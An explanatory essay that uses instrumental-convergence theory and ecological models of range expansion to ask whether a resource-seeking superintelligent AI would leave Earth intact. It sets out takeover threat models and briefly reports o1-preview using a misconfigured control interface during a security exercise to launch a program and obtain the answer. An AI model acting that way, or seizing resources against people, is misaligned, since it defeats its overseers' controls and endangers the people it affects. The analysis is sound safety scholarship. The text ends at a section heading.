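# Would an expanding AI spare Earth? Evidence from the ecology of range expansion

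## What does it mean for an expanding agent to spare its starting habitat?

Range expansion is the spread of a population into territory it did not occupy before. Ecologists study it in plants and animals, archaeologists in human settlers, and economists in industries that move on to fresh forests, fisheries and ore. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have added a hypothetical case in which engineers build an AI that is more capable than people, has its own goals and can run factories in space. Its industry could then spread through the solar system, much as a species spreads from its starting habitat, the place where its expansion begins. The AI's starting habitat would be Earth, which is home to nearly all known life.

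### The claim that space makes Earth safe

Some writers think an expanding AI would spare Earth because space is so large. The mathematical physicist Frank Tipler (2015) argued in *AI's Will Save Us All* that people and AIs have nothing to fight over, since people can live only in a thin shell of oxygen around one small planet, while AIs will have the whole universe to expand into. He predicted that AIs will "leave the Earth, and never look back", as most human beings once left the East African Rift Valley. In *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence*, Kornetzke (2026) grants that an AI might come to see people as a threat, but still asks "why stay here?", given the asteroids, the other planets and the Sun's output.

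The premise that most resources lie beyond Earth is sound. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of deep learning, told a 2017 summit that most lie outside "our thin film of biosphere" and that Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light (TelecomTV, *Moonshot*, 2017). He gave this as a reason to expect AIs to expand where humans cannot follow, but did not infer that they would leave Earth alone.

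Earth's small size alone is a weak argument that an AI would spare it, since a small thing can still be worth taking. The argument is stronger when its defenders add that Earth is a bad place for machines. An essay in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) describes the biosphere as far from optimal for advanced AI. According to *The Limits to AIs*, an essay Ugo Bardi wrote with the AI model Claude, a solar panel in orbit at Earth's distance from the Sun receives 1,360 watts per square metre, without night or weather, while the best sites on the ground average about 200. Lifting Earth's minerals into space also takes a lot of energy because of the planet's gravity.

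Bardi relates this to the ecological principle that two species cannot live indefinitely on the same limiting resource. In 1934 the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause put two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, into one flask with one food supply, and one of them died out. Competing species can still both survive if they live in different places. Trees shade out grass on the lower slopes of a mountain, but the grass persists above the treeline, where it is too cold for trees. Bardi expects a similar division between machines and people, with machines in orbit and in the sunny deserts, and people in the cloudy forests, deltas and high latitudes where solar panels do badly. Bardi estimates that 30 to 40 percent of ice-free land is poor for panels and decent for people.

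The comparison is weak, as Bardi partly concedes, because trees cannot grow above the treeline at all, while solar panels still work in cloudy regions, though less well. The boundary between machines and people would therefore depend on where panels were profitable, and it would move if the machines improved or wanted more.

In its strongest form, the claim is that an AI that has outgrown Earth has no reason to consume it. Nearly all the matter and energy in the solar system lies off Earth, where the AI can gather it more easily and people do not compete for it. Consuming Earth would therefore bring the AI almost nothing and cause it some trouble.

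An AI that can reach the asteroids doesn't have to leave Earth. It has a reason to keep using Earth for as long as it gains more resources from exploiting the planet than it uses in doing so.

The forum post *but why would the ai kill us* argues that an AI can harvest energy from both the Sun and the biosphere. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar argument by comparing the AI's treatment of us to our treatment of chimpanzees. Humans have plenty of land, and most of us bear chimpanzees no malice, yet we clear their forests because we can keep our own land and take theirs too. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, compares the light Earth needs to a sum of money that is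 trivial to a billionaire, who still will not give it away for nothing.

### Why an AI would gather resources at all

Both sides of this exchange are discussing an expanding optimizer, an agent, such as an advanced AI, that acquires resources and copies its productive capacity to pursue a goal. The usual reason to expect an AI to be one is instrumental convergence, the idea that some things help with almost any goal. Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom developed this idea between 2008 and 2012. An agent that wants to prove theorems and an agent that wants to make paperclips both do better with more energy, matter and computers, so both have a reason to collect them.

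In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) turned this into a mathematical model and used it to respond to Tipler by name. The model's universe is divided into regions. In each region, the agent can take actions that use up resources, produce them, or both, and it can move the resources it gains between regions. It scores the final state of every region, adds up the scores and picks the plan with the highest total. The paper focuses on regions to which the agent is indifferent, where nothing that happens changes the region's score.

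Take one such region and call it Earth. Let *u* be the best score the agent can reach in the rest of the universe using only what the rest of the universe supplies. Let *U* be the score it can reach there with Earth's resources added, where the taking pays for itself (building solar panels costs energy, but the panels return it). Let Δ be the largest difference that the state of Earth can make to the agent's own score. The theorem is that if

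*U* > *u* + Δ,

then every optimal plan takes resources from Earth. For an agent that is indifferent to Earth, Δ is zero and any gain is enough.

So in the model, the agent leaves Earth untouched only if taking its resources yields no net gain, if those resources would add nothing to what the agent can already achieve, or if the agent cares enough about what happens there. The abundance of space matters only if it affects one of these conditions, which is why Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that more energy elsewhere "is not sufficient". On the first condition, they point out that each square metre of land receives on the order of 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and holds on the order of 10⁸ joules in living matter, and that humans have long gained a surplus by exploiting these resources.

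A toy example in the same paper shows how much an agent might take. Each region is a row of bits, each 0 or 1. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or use a unit to flip a bit, and it wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. As long as enough 0s remain elsewhere for it to fix, it burns all the bits, or all but one, in the region it is indifferent to. In a region it does care about, it sets bits to 1 or burns them, leaving at most one 0. An AI that cared about Earth in its own way might likewise rebuild it to suit itself.

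This proves less than the toy example suggests. The general theorem shows only that the agent takes *something* from Earth, and one solar farm in the Sahara would satisfy that. Only the final state counts in the model, so the agent loses nothing by delaying and can always return for whatever it left. A real AI in a hurry might judge that a machine working on Earth would be more useful in the asteroid belt. The model also assumes an all-knowing maximizer without rivals, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge as a limitation.

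An AI that already had enough resources would gain nothing from Earth's. But *If Anyone Builds It* argues that an AI with many goals would keep wanting more if even one of them could never be fully satisfied. A person's need for oxygen is easy to satisfy, but a wish to improve the world is not, and someone who has both still wants more. Even an AI whose only goal was to paint a particular car red could use more energy to check that the car was red and to defend it against repainting.

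Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, also starts from the fact that agents have many goals but reaches a different conclusion. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. The claim that most agents will pursue a resource is stronger than the claim that it is useful for most goals. The claim that they will pursue it until humanity permanently loses control is much stronger still, and Thorstad finds that the leading arguments do not establish it. The disagreement is about what other goals the AI has. One insatiable goal is enough to keep an agent expanding, but the agent may still leave people's land alone if it also has a firm moral concern for them.

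The two camps offer little direct evidence about AI goals. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and it refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. The refusal shows that the model understood the objection, but it is weak evidence about what a system with real power would do. Yudkowsky points to a security exercise in which the program that OpenAI's o1-preview was meant to attack had failed to start. The model used a misconfigured control interface to launch a new copy of the program that printed the answer. It was persistent, but the sandbox still contained it.

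Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a middle position that seems about right. Tarsney draws an agent's preferences at random to represent not knowing its aims, and finds some truth in the idea that power is useful by default. But we often can't rank an agent's options by how much power they offer until we know what the agent wants, so the idea may be of little use for predicting what it will do. The idea is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, and an AI that could expand through the solar system could be one of them.

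### Words from ecology

The collared dove's spread from the Balkans across Europe during the twentieth century is a familiar range expansion. The *front* is the moving edge of an expansion, where numbers are still low. The few doves nesting in Norfolk in 1955, when the species first bred in Britain, were part of the front. *Carrying capacity*, written *K*, is the population at which a place's resources allow no further growth. A pasture that can feed at most forty sheep year after year has a *K* of forty.

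A species' *native range* is the region where it evolved alongside its competitors, prey and enemies. The grey squirrel's native range is the woodland of eastern North America. An *introduction site* is a place outside the native range where an invader first becomes established, such as the park in Cheshire where a landowner released grey squirrels in 1876. Either can be a starting habitat. Grey squirrels spread through England from Cheshire and many later release sites, and their effect on the woods around those sites is a separate question from their ancestors' effect on the woods of Virginia.

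### What counts as sparing

An expanding agent spares its starting habitat by leaving it in a state where the other inhabitants go on living. The agent's motive doesn't matter, so an AI that guards Earth and an AI that forgets about it both spare it. The habitat must also stay in that state. Loggers who leave a forest standing for ten years because they are busy elsewhere, then cut it down, have not spared it.

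An expanding agent can spare its starting habitat to different degrees. *Full sparing* keeps the habitat intact, with working forests, oceans and climate, and people living among them. *Partial sparing* keeps only some inhabitants alive, for instance people in a world the AI has heavily altered. It ranges from a countryside dotted with solar farms to a few thousand people in an enclosure. With no sparing, nothing in the old habitat survives. Bardi's vision of the future is warm, but it is still partial sparing. The machines mine whatever people have not already mined, and a smaller human population gets by on materials recycled from ruins, perhaps as farmers.

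Arguments about AI shift between these grades partly because the verb "leave" can mean either to go away from something or to let it be. Using it conflates three questions that have separate answers.

- Does the agent depart? A family that emigrates has departed. A firm that opens a second factory abroad has not.
- Does it stop consuming the place? A mine owner can move to another continent while the mine goes on digging.
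- Do the other inhabitants survive? They may live well beside a neighbour who never moves away and takes little, and they gain nothing from a departure that comes after the last tree has gone.

Three of the futures described above come out differently on these questions:

| Whose picture | Does the AI depart? | Does it stop consuming Earth? | Do people survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tipler | Yes | Yes | Yes, until the ageing Sun destroys the biosphere |
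| Bardi | Mostly | No, some mining and solar farming continue | Yes, in smaller numbers and short of minerals |
| If Anyone Builds It, on an AI that a few solar systems would satisfy | It spreads outward | Not before Earth is uninhabitable | No |

The last row depends on where the AI starts. Even an AI with modest final goals has to begin on Earth, and the most direct way to reach the resources it wants may be to use up those around it first. Tipler concludes that Earth would be safe because the AI would leave, without considering this stage of local resource use.

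### What ecology can and cannot settle

Ecologists have studied many expansions, and their work provides mechanisms and base rates, which armchair argument lacks. The mechanisms explain how crowding, distance, food and enemies determine what an expanding population does at its edge and at its origin. The base rates measure how often an outcome occurs among all comparable cases, such as how many of a hundred species that people carry to a new continent establish themselves, and how many of those drive another species extinct. Without base rates, anyone can win the argument by choosing a suitable example, such as a harmless dove or a destructive rat.

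*Would contact with extraterrestrials benefit or harm humanity?* (2011) applies the biology of invasive species to visitors from space. It allows that an alien organism might occupy a niche that no life on Earth uses and do no damage.

How well the comparison fits depends partly on what form advanced AI takes. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) contrasts a single optimizer that pushes its objective to the extreme with a population of competing agents, which is more like an invasive species. In a population, selection can work against extremes that reduce an agent's fitness. Ecology applies most directly to the population, while economic models of how an owner uses up a resource may be a better guide to the single optimizer. It is also unclear whether Earth would be more like an AI's native range or an introduction site.

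The ecological record is relevant to an AI that gives no weight to the people around it, as a squirrel gives no weight to the beech whose bark it strips. Data on animals can't predict whether an AI will be like that. An AI might give weight to people, because its makers managed to instil that or for some reason nobody planned, and the pull of resources would then be only one consideration among others.

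## Does spreading outward relieve pressure on the place where the spread began?

In ecologists' standard model of range expansion, which combines growth and movement, the origin fills up whether or not there is empty land beyond it. The model therefore contradicts the idea that a population with somewhere to go will thin out at home, which is suggested by Tipler's comparison of AIs leaving Earth to people leaving the Rift Valley.

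### Growth plus movement

Take growth first. In a single place that nobody enters or leaves, a small population multiplies at some rate *r* per year, and its growth slows as it nears the carrying capacity *K*. The usual equation for this is logistic growth:

*dN/dt* = *rN*(1 − *N*/*K*),

where *N* is the number of individuals. On the pasture that feeds forty sheep, a flock of four grows at nine tenths of its unhindered rate per head, a flock of twenty at half, and a flock of forty not at all. Any flock that starts above zero and below forty climbs towards forty.

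When animals wander at random, the population can spread into empty land without any of them seeking it out. If a hundred animals live on one side of a line and ten on the other, and each is equally likely to cross, about ten times as many cross towards the emptier side as cross back. *A Stable Finite-Difference Scheme for Population Growth and Diffusion on a Map* models this by making the net flow of animals proportional to the slope of the population density. A constant *D*, the diffusivity, measures how fast they wander. With a *D* of 10 km² per year, an animal typically ends the year about 6 km from where it began.

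Growth and movement together make the Fisher-KPP equation, which the geneticist Ronald Fisher and the Soviet mathematicians Kolmogorov, Petrovskii and Piskunov published independently in 1937. For a population of density *u* at position *x* and time *t*, it is

∂*u*/∂*t* = *D* ∂²*u*/∂*x*² + *ru*(1 − *u*/*K*).

The term with *D* is positive where the neighbouring ground is more crowded on average, negative where it is emptier, and zero where density is the same all around. Researchers have used simple extensions of this equation to model the human settlement of continents, the regrowth of forest in Puerto Rico and the spread of cancer cells (Simpson and McCue, 2024, *Fisher-KPP-type models of biological invasion*).

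The speed of the front follows from a short argument, which *Modelling of spatial infection spread through heterogeneous population* sets out. At the leading edge there are so few animals that crowding doesn't matter, and the growth term is simply *ru*. Suppose that density there falls off with distance as exp(−λ(*x* − *ct*)), where *c* is the speed of the front and λ is its steepness. Putting this into the equation gives

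*c* = *D*λ + *r*/λ.

The right-hand side is smallest when λ = √(*r*/*D*), which gives a minimum front speed of 2√(*rD*). In Simpson and McCue's simulations, populations that started concentrated near the origin settled close to this speed. *K* does not appear in the formula. The few animals at the edge, which have room to breed, set the pace, and crowding further back does not affect it.

Behind the front, density rises to the carrying capacity, *K*, and stays there. *Invasion dynamics of super invaders* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Aronson and Weinberger proved this in the 1970s. An observer travelling outward from the origin more slowly than the front would eventually find the land all around at carrying capacity. *Ecological invasion in competition-diffusion systems* (2018) describes the long-run outcome as "essentially unchanged" from logistic growth without movement. This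 is because random movement causes a net loss of animals from a place only while its surroundings are emptier. Once the surroundings have filled up too, as many animals arrive each year as leave.

The classic historical test is the spread of the muskrat. Five muskrats escaped from a farm near Prague in 1905, and their descendants spread across Europe in less than three decades. The ecologist J. G. Skellam measured the area of their range on a map and plotted its square root, which is proportional to the radius, against the year. Du and colleagues report that the points lay on a straight line, as they would if the front moved at constant speed. This is good evidence for the model's front but no evidence about the interior, since a map of the range doesn't show how many muskrats lived around Prague.

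### How much relief emigration gives

A species with *r* = 1 per year and *D* = 10 km² per year multiplies by about 2.7 each year while its population is small, and its front moves at 2√10, or about 6.3 km a year. At the origin, logistic growth from 0.1% to 99.9% of *K* takes 2 ln(999)/*r*, or about 14 years. The front is then less than 90 km away. If the land stretches 2,000 km from the origin, the front takes about three more centuries to cross the rest, and the origin is full throughout.

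The figure of 14 years leaves out the animals that wander off while the surroundings are still empty. Suppose all the founders start at one spot. While numbers are low, density at that spot is proportional to

e^(*rt*) / (4π*Dt*),

because births multiply the population by e^(*rt*) and wandering spreads it over an area that grows in proportion to time. Between the tenth year and the eleventh, births multiply the density by 2.7, and spreading divides it by 1.1. Emigration therefore delays the filling of the origin by a few years but doesn't prevent it.

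Emigration can hold a population down for good if the emigrants never return and nobody replaces them. Let the home population lose members at a steady rate *m* per year. Logistic growth then balances the loss at

*N* = *K*(1 − *m*/*r*).

With *r* = 1, a loss of 10% a year to emigration leaves the home population at 90% of *K*. The reduction depends on the ratio of the emigration rate to the growth rate, so the same loss shrinks a slow-growing population more. With *r* = 0.02, which is fast for people, a loss of 1% a year halves the population. Something like this happened in Ireland, where the population fell from about 8.2 million in 1841 to 4.4 million in 1911, first through famine and then through decades of emigration. By contrast, an AI that could copy its factories on Earth within months would have to ship them out at a similar pace to keep their number down, and it would have no obvious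 reason to do so.

### What happens to the things the population consumes

The Fisher-KPP equation contains only the expanding population. To see what becomes of something it eats or mines, let *S* be the amount of that resource on each square kilometre, *S*max the amount when nobody uses it, and *g* its regrowth rate when scarce. Let a population at carrying capacity remove a fraction *h* of the remaining stock per year. Behind the front,

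*dS/dt* = *gS*(1 − *S*/*S*max) − *hS*,

and the stock settles at *S*max(1 − *h*/*g*) if it regrows faster than the population removes it. Otherwise it dwindles to nothing. For *h* = 0.2, the results are as follows:

| Regrowth rate *g*, per year | Share of the resource left behind the front |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 20% |
| 0.2 or less | Nothing in the end |
| 0 | Half after 3.5 years, 1% after 23 years, nothing in the end |

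Grass might belong in the first row, slow-growing trees near the bottom, and metal ore in the last row. The origin has held a full population the longest, so a slowly renewing resource is scarcest there. In the example above, land 63 km out is about ten years behind the origin. The stock therefore ranges from untouched at the front to depleted at the origin.

This calculation assumes that the population can live on something else, so that *K* stays the same as the resource runs down. Suppose instead that the population depends on the resource, and that each individual has a birth rate of *bS* and a death rate of *m*. The population then grows when *S* is above *m*/*b* and shrinks when *S* is below it, so the stock settles at *m*/*b* however fast it renews. Faster renewal feeds more consumers but leaves no more of the resource. A more efficient consumer can survive on a smaller stock, so it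 leaves less. If the resource doesn't renew at all, the consumers eventually starve and the place empties, but only after they have used up most of what was there.

### The light cage

A population could go on growing without becoming more crowded if its territory grew as fast as its numbers. This can work for a while, but exponential growth outruns any expansion at a limited speed. Suppose numbers grow at a rate *r* per year and the population occupies a sphere of space with radius *R*, which has to keep pace. Volume is proportional to *R*³, so the radius must grow at a rate of *r*/3 per year, and the boundary must move outward at a speed of *rR*/3. The larger the sphere, the faster its boundary has to move. If nothing can travel faster than *v*, the boundary reaches that speed at

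*R* = 3*v*/*r*.

If a population grows 2% a year and its density stays constant, its boundary must move at the speed of light by the time it is 150 light-years out, in a galaxy roughly 100,000 light-years across. After that, the radius can grow only in proportion to time and the volume only as the cube of time, while a population growing at a constant rate keeps doubling at regular intervals.

On flat ground, the range is an area instead of a volume, so the 3 in the formula becomes a 2. The animals in the worked example reach their limit less than 13 km from where they started. Beyond that distance, their range cannot grow by a factor of 2.7 each year, so their population can't either.

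In 2002, McInnes named the limit for space travellers the "light cage". *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) reports that McInnes assumed a civilization growing 1% a year from a sphere the size of Earth, and calculated that it would reach the cage, 300 light-years in radius, after 8,000 years. A real civilization would reach it sooner, because the calculation assumes people can live as densely throughout interstellar space as in the first sphere. The radius does not depend on the starting size.

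Wiley repeated the calculation for a front moving at a twentieth of the speed of light, to allow for slower ships and decades of rebuilding at each stop. The cage shrinks to 15 light-years, a region with 52 stars, and the civilization fills it in about 7,000 years. Wiley concludes that interstellar travel "hardly provides any population relief at all".

The distance depends on the growth rate. In 1975 the astrophysicist Sebastian von Hoerner used the human population growth rate at the time, about 2% a year, to calculate a limit of roughly 50 parsecs (160 light-years), which people would reach around 2500. Mullan and Haqq-Misra repeated the calculation in *Population Growth, Energy Use* (2018) with growth of 0.87 to 1.23% a year, and found a limit of 70 to 100 parsecs, which people would reach between 2900 and 3400.

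Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, apply the same reasoning to energy. They start from present world energy production and let it grow at 15% a year, the recent growth rate of electricity use by AI. After about 60 years, demand would equal all the sunlight that Earth intercepts, and after about 200 it would equal the Sun's whole output. The Sun's output is some two billion times as large as Earth's share of it, yet at that rate it provides only about 140 more years of growth. In general, if growth continues at a constant rate *r*, a territory *F* times as rich allows ln(*F*)/*r* more years of it. Growth of 15% a year is unlikely to last for two centuries, and Nachtrieb and Smith list rising electricity prices and better efficiency among the things that could slow it. But the formula holds at any constant rate, and it weakens the argument from the vastness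 of space because it shows that a huge increase in room postpones crowding by only a modest time if growth continues.

*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) reports that McInnes expected a civilization at the light cage either to collapse or to agree to limit its growth. Wiley points out that human population growth already seems to be levelling off, before anyone has travelled to another star. A civilization like that might never reach the light cage, but the cause would be restraint at home, which would work just as well without any colonies.

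McInnes also considered a civilization that grows exponentially at its frontier and stops growing wherever it reaches the limits of local resources. It can fill the galaxy in a few million years without collapsing. Its expansion is again a Fisher-KPP wave, with a moving edge and a full interior. So the light cage argument doesn't rule out endless expansion, but it shows that expansion alone can't keep the interior from filling.

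### Who lives at the edge and who lives in the core

The basic model treats all individuals as alike. In real expansions, the animals at the front often come to differ from those at the origin, and if the whole population became prone to keep moving, the core might empty. The best-studied case is the cane toad, a South American native that people took to Hawai'i in 1932 and from there to Queensland in 1935 to control insects in sugar cane. As the toads spread west across tropical Australia, their front sped up from less than 15 km a year to more than 50. The Fisher-KPP equation, with its constant *r* and *D*, cannot produce this acceleration.

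*Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads* (Shine, Alford and colleagues, 2021) combined 44 radio-tracking studies of 650 toads in French Guiana, Hawai'i and Australia. Toads moved little in the native range, Hawai'i and eastern Australia. Across tropical Australia, average daily movement rose from about 20 metres to 200 metres towards the invasion front. The offspring of Australian toads inherit some of this tendency even when raised in captivity, so the toads have evolved and are not merely reacting to new country.

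Shine and colleagues attribute much of the change to *spatial sorting*. In each generation, only the toads that travel furthest reach the leading edge, where they breed with one another, and some of their young travel even further. Natural selection also helps, since toads at the front have few competitors. The process needs a long stretch of suitable ground. In Hawai'i, where habitable land is patchy, toads have not become more mobile. The front heading south into cooler New South Wales still advances by less than 10 km a year.

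Weiss-Lehman, Hufbauer and Melbourne (2017), in *Rapid trait evolution drives increased speed and variance in experimental range expansions*, tested the role of sorting directly. They let red flour beetles spread along 60 chains of small boxes filled with flour. In some chains they shuffled the beetles' locations every generation, keeping the number in each box the same, so that good travellers could not gather at the edge. After eight generations, the unshuffled populations had spread 6% faster on average. Descendants of their edge beetles dispersed 92% more than descendants of their core beetles at low density. They also had a growth rate 9.9% below that of the shuffled populations, perhaps because harmful genes had built up in the small groups at the front.

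Traits that evolve at the edge of a range change once the edge has moved on. In *Tradeoffs between dispersal and reproduction at an invasion front of cane toads*, Kelehear and Shine (2020) dissected more than 1,200 toads from one area near Darwin over three years, beginning three years after the first toads arrived. Females' legs became shorter for their body size, and heads became wider in both sexes between the first year and the second. Both changes suggest that the toads became less mobile. Toads with longer legs tended to have smaller gonads, which suggests a trade-off between travelling and breeding, but leg length explained less than 2% of the variation in gonad size.

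In the same study, mark-recapture work at the main site found no toad that stayed for more than a year. Toad density still rose every year during the sampling, because new arrivals more than replaced the toads that left. Numbers fell from 2012 onward, which the logistic model would not produce, so a real core population can decline after reaching its peak.

Perkins, Boettiger and Phillips (2016), in *After the games are over*, used a model to study why dispersal declines once the front has passed. Two types competed for the same space, one spreading 20% faster than the other as measured by *D*. When the fast type had no competitive disadvantage, it reached distant land first and stayed more common than at the start, eventually across the whole range. When it competed less well in crowded conditions, the slow type replaced it everywhere. Perkins and colleagues conclude that dispersal can fall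 lastingly below its original level only if faster dispersers have such a disadvantage. Western bluebirds fit this account, since less aggressive males disperse less and put more effort into caring for their young. In both versions of the model, the land behind the front is full, and the disadvantage affects which type lives there.

The types that lead an expansion may even be almost absent from its core. Keenan and Cornell (2021), in *Anomalous invasion dynamics due to dispersal polymorphism and dispersal–reproduction trade-offs*, simulated a species with three strains, one of which outcompeted the other two wherever the population was dense. The other two, one that bred fast and one that travelled far, still set the speed of the front. Rare mutations between them let the pair advance faster than any of the three strains could alone. Keenan and Cornell expect this to apply mainly to microbes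 and viruses, whose populations are large enough. In such a species, the front would consist mostly of travellers and fast breeders, while the strain best suited to crowding filled the ground behind them.

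## Why do invaders damage new ground more than their native range?

In many places, a plant-eater or predator has a full population and nearly all the other species survive. The same species can devastate a new place when people carry it there. The emerald ash borer, a green beetle from north-east Asia, is an unusually good case for finding out why, because ecologists have studied its attacks on the same kinds of tree on two continents.

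The beetle's larvae harm an ash tree by chewing through the bark and feeding on the living layers underneath, which carry food and water. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2010), in *The Biology and Ecology of the Emerald Ash Borer*, found that one larva eats a winding tunnel 35 to 41 cm long, and that a tree dies within two or three years once tunnels encircle its trunk. Whether a tree dies therefore depends on how many larvae survive in it.

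### The beetle in Asia

In its native range the borer is a secondary pest, meaning it mostly attacks trees already weakened by drought, disease or old age. When Wang and colleagues surveyed northern China in 2004, they found low infestation rates in the north-eastern provinces, except in plantations on a university campus in Harbin.

Asian ash species evolved alongside the beetle and have some resistance to it. A tree can kill a larva, for instance, by growing new tissue over its tunnel. The beetle also has enemies in Asia, including parasitoid wasps, whose young develop in or on another insect and kill it. Near Tianjin, China, one such wasp killed up to 60% of borer larvae, and fungi infected about 11%. Woodpeckers attacked only 15% of the trees and ate 26% of the larvae in them, or 4% of all larvae, but *Quantifying the Impact of Woodpecker Predation on Population Dynamics* (Jennings, Gould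 and colleagues, 2013) cites a figure of about 40% from Russia.

### The beetle around Detroit

The borer reached the Detroit area by the 1990s, but nobody detected it there until 2002. By 2017 it had spread to 31 states and killed hundreds of millions of trees, according to *White Ash Survival in the Core of the Emerald Ash Borer Invasion* (Robinett, 2017).

The longest records come from the Upper Huron River watershed, near the township where the invasion seems to have begun, and are reviewed in *Understanding and Managing Emerald Ash Borer Impacts on Ash Forests* (Kolka, D'Amato and colleagues, 2018). Tree rings date the first deaths in the watershed to 1994. By 2005 the beetle had killed 40% of ash trees with stems thicker than 2.5 cm, and by 2009 it had killed 99.7%. Losses were similar in many other places. *Identification of potential insect ecological interactions using a metabarcoding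 approach* reports that mortality often exceeds 99% within six to ten years of the beetle's arrival.

Between 2004 and 2006, ash mortality fell by 2% for each kilometre from the beetles' presumed introduction site. By 2007 more than 90% of ash had died across the whole watershed and the difference had almost disappeared, so distance had only delayed the damage. Beetles had been flying outward for more than a decade, but this did not save the trees where they started. Ash died at similar rates regardless of how common it was in a stand or which other trees grew there.

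In *A regional assessment of emerald ash borer impacts*, Morin, Pugh and colleagues (2015) found the same sequence on a larger scale. For several years after the beetle reaches a county, few extra trees die. The death rate then climbs steeply, and losses continue until very little live ash remains.

The surviving ashes around Detroit were mostly seedlings and saplings too thin for the beetle to use. Ecologists call them an orphaned cohort, because their parents are dead and no younger seedlings are following them. Researchers who searched the soil in 2007 and 2008 found no viable ash seeds, and after 2008 they found no newly sprouted seedlings. The surviving young trees can live in the shade for years, and one grew less than a centimetre between 2009 and 2016. Those that do grow become thick enough for the beetle to attack.

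The forest is still there, partly spared because the borer eats little besides ash. Oaks and maples are likely to fill many of the gaps. Other species have suffered indirectly. One expert assessment lists 98 kinds of invertebrate that the loss of ash may endanger, and invasive shrubs such as Amur honeysuckle have grown faster where dead trees let in light.

Some stands did better. In 17 small groves near Detroit where almost every tree was a green ash, the beetle had killed 58% of the trees, reducing them from about 1,500 per hectare to 635 (Kashian 2016, *Sprouting and seed production may promote persistence of green ash*). Many dead trunks sprouted from the base, and in 2011, a good seed year, 27% of the larger shoots bore seed. In the mixed forests of the Upper Huron, such shoots soon died, perhaps because taller trees shaded them.

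### Missing enemies or defenceless trees?

When the beetle moved to Michigan, it left its enemies behind and met trees with little resistance to it. Either change could explain the damage. Foresters and gardeners accidentally made it possible to test the two explanations separately when they planted ash trees far from where the trees evolved.

In China, North American ash trees grow where all the ash borer's usual enemies live. The beetle severely infested white ash in the north-east in the 1960s, and foresters there later stopped planting it. Near Tianjin, Wang and colleagues found the beetle in up to 94.7% of trees in the worst-hit plots of velvet ash, another North American species, even though parasitoid wasps were attacking the beetle in the same forest. In *Introduced plants induce rise of a native pest and facilitate invasion*, Dang, Wei and colleagues traced the effect of foreign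 ash planted in the beetle's native range from 1900 onward. Infestations gradually became more frequent and severe, and the first recorded outbreak came 30 to 50 years after the foreign trees arrived.

Baranchikov, Seraya and Grinash made the opposite comparison at a botanical garden in Moscow, thousands of kilometres from the borer's native range. They found that the borer killed 81 to 90% of the garden's North American ash and 70 to 100% of its European ash between 2010 and 2014. Some Asian ash trees also died in those years, but they showed no trace of the borer.

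| | Asian ash | North American ash |
|---|---|---|
| Within the beetle's native range, among its usual enemies | Low infestation, mostly of weakened trees | Up to 94.7% of trees infested near Tianjin |
| Outside its native range, without most of those enemies | No trace of the beetle in dead trees in Moscow | 81 to 90% killed in Moscow, over 99% in many Michigan stands |

In this table, the kind of tree matters more than whether the beetle's enemies are present. The comparison is rough, because infested trees are not necessarily dead, and the velvet ash near Tianjin were easier targets, being young trees in a dense, single-species plantation. But it suggests that resistance protects Asian ash even where the beetle's enemies are missing, and that those enemies cannot protect ash that lacks resistance.

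An experiment by Jennings and colleagues helps to explain why. They stapled window screening around sections of infested ash trunks in New York to keep woodpeckers out. By late winter, 97% of the larvae behind the screens were alive, compared with 66% of those in the open. The researchers estimated that each female would leave about 50 daughters in the next generation behind the screens and 30 in the open. A population grows when each female leaves more than one daughter, so the woodpeckers only slowed its growth, even though they ate nearly a third of the larvae.

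These estimates start from 52 possible daughters per female. Suppose enemies killed larvae at the high rates found in Asia: wasps took 60%, woodpeckers took 40% of the rest, and fungi killed 11% of what remained. About 21% of larvae would survive, and each female would leave

52 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.89 ≈ 11

daughters. To stop the population growing, something would have to kill 98% of the offspring before they bred. The starting figure of 52 is too high, because it treats every egg in a dissected female, ripe or unripe, as one that she would lay and that would hatch. When Jennings and colleagues glued eggs to trees in Maryland, only 54% hatched. Allowing for that still leaves six daughters per female. Some adults also die before they finish laying, but the size of the gap suggests that tree resistance does much of the work in Asia.

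One enemy can also reduce the number of larvae that another kills. On the Maryland trees, larvae survived equally well whether or not cages kept woodpeckers out. Wasps killed more larvae on the caged trees, which suggests that woodpeckers on the uncaged trees ate some larvae that wasps would otherwise have killed.

American scientists have tested the role of enemies more directly by importing them. They began releasing three species of Asian parasitoid wasp in Michigan in 2007 and added a fourth in 2015. The most successful of the first three, *Tetrastichus planipennisi*, cut the beetle's population growth rate in saplings by more than half, according to a study reviewed in Kolka and colleagues' volume. The wasp is much less effective in trunks thicker than about 12 cm, because its egg-laying tube is too short to get through the bark.

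The best evidence that the wasps save trees comes from *Potential Impacts of Emerald Ash Borer Biocontrol on Ash Health and Recovery* (Kashian, Bauer and colleagues, 2018), which compared plots with and without wasp releases at five sites in central Michigan. Between 2012 and 2015, 3.2% of ash trees more than 4 cm thick died in the release plots and 20.8% in the others. The true benefit could be larger, because the wasps had spread into the comparison plots too. But the study's other results were inconsistent, and it covered only five sites over three years. *Influence of anthranilic diamide insecticides on emerald ash borer* gives similarly mixed figures for the fourth wasp, *Spathius galinae*, which killed 11% of larvae in one Michigan study and 43 to 60% in another. The share of larvae that wasps kill has generally risen where releases have gone on for a long time. So the return of the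 beetle's enemies seems to help young ash, but nobody has yet shown that the wasps can keep beetle numbers low permanently.

### Enemy release in other species

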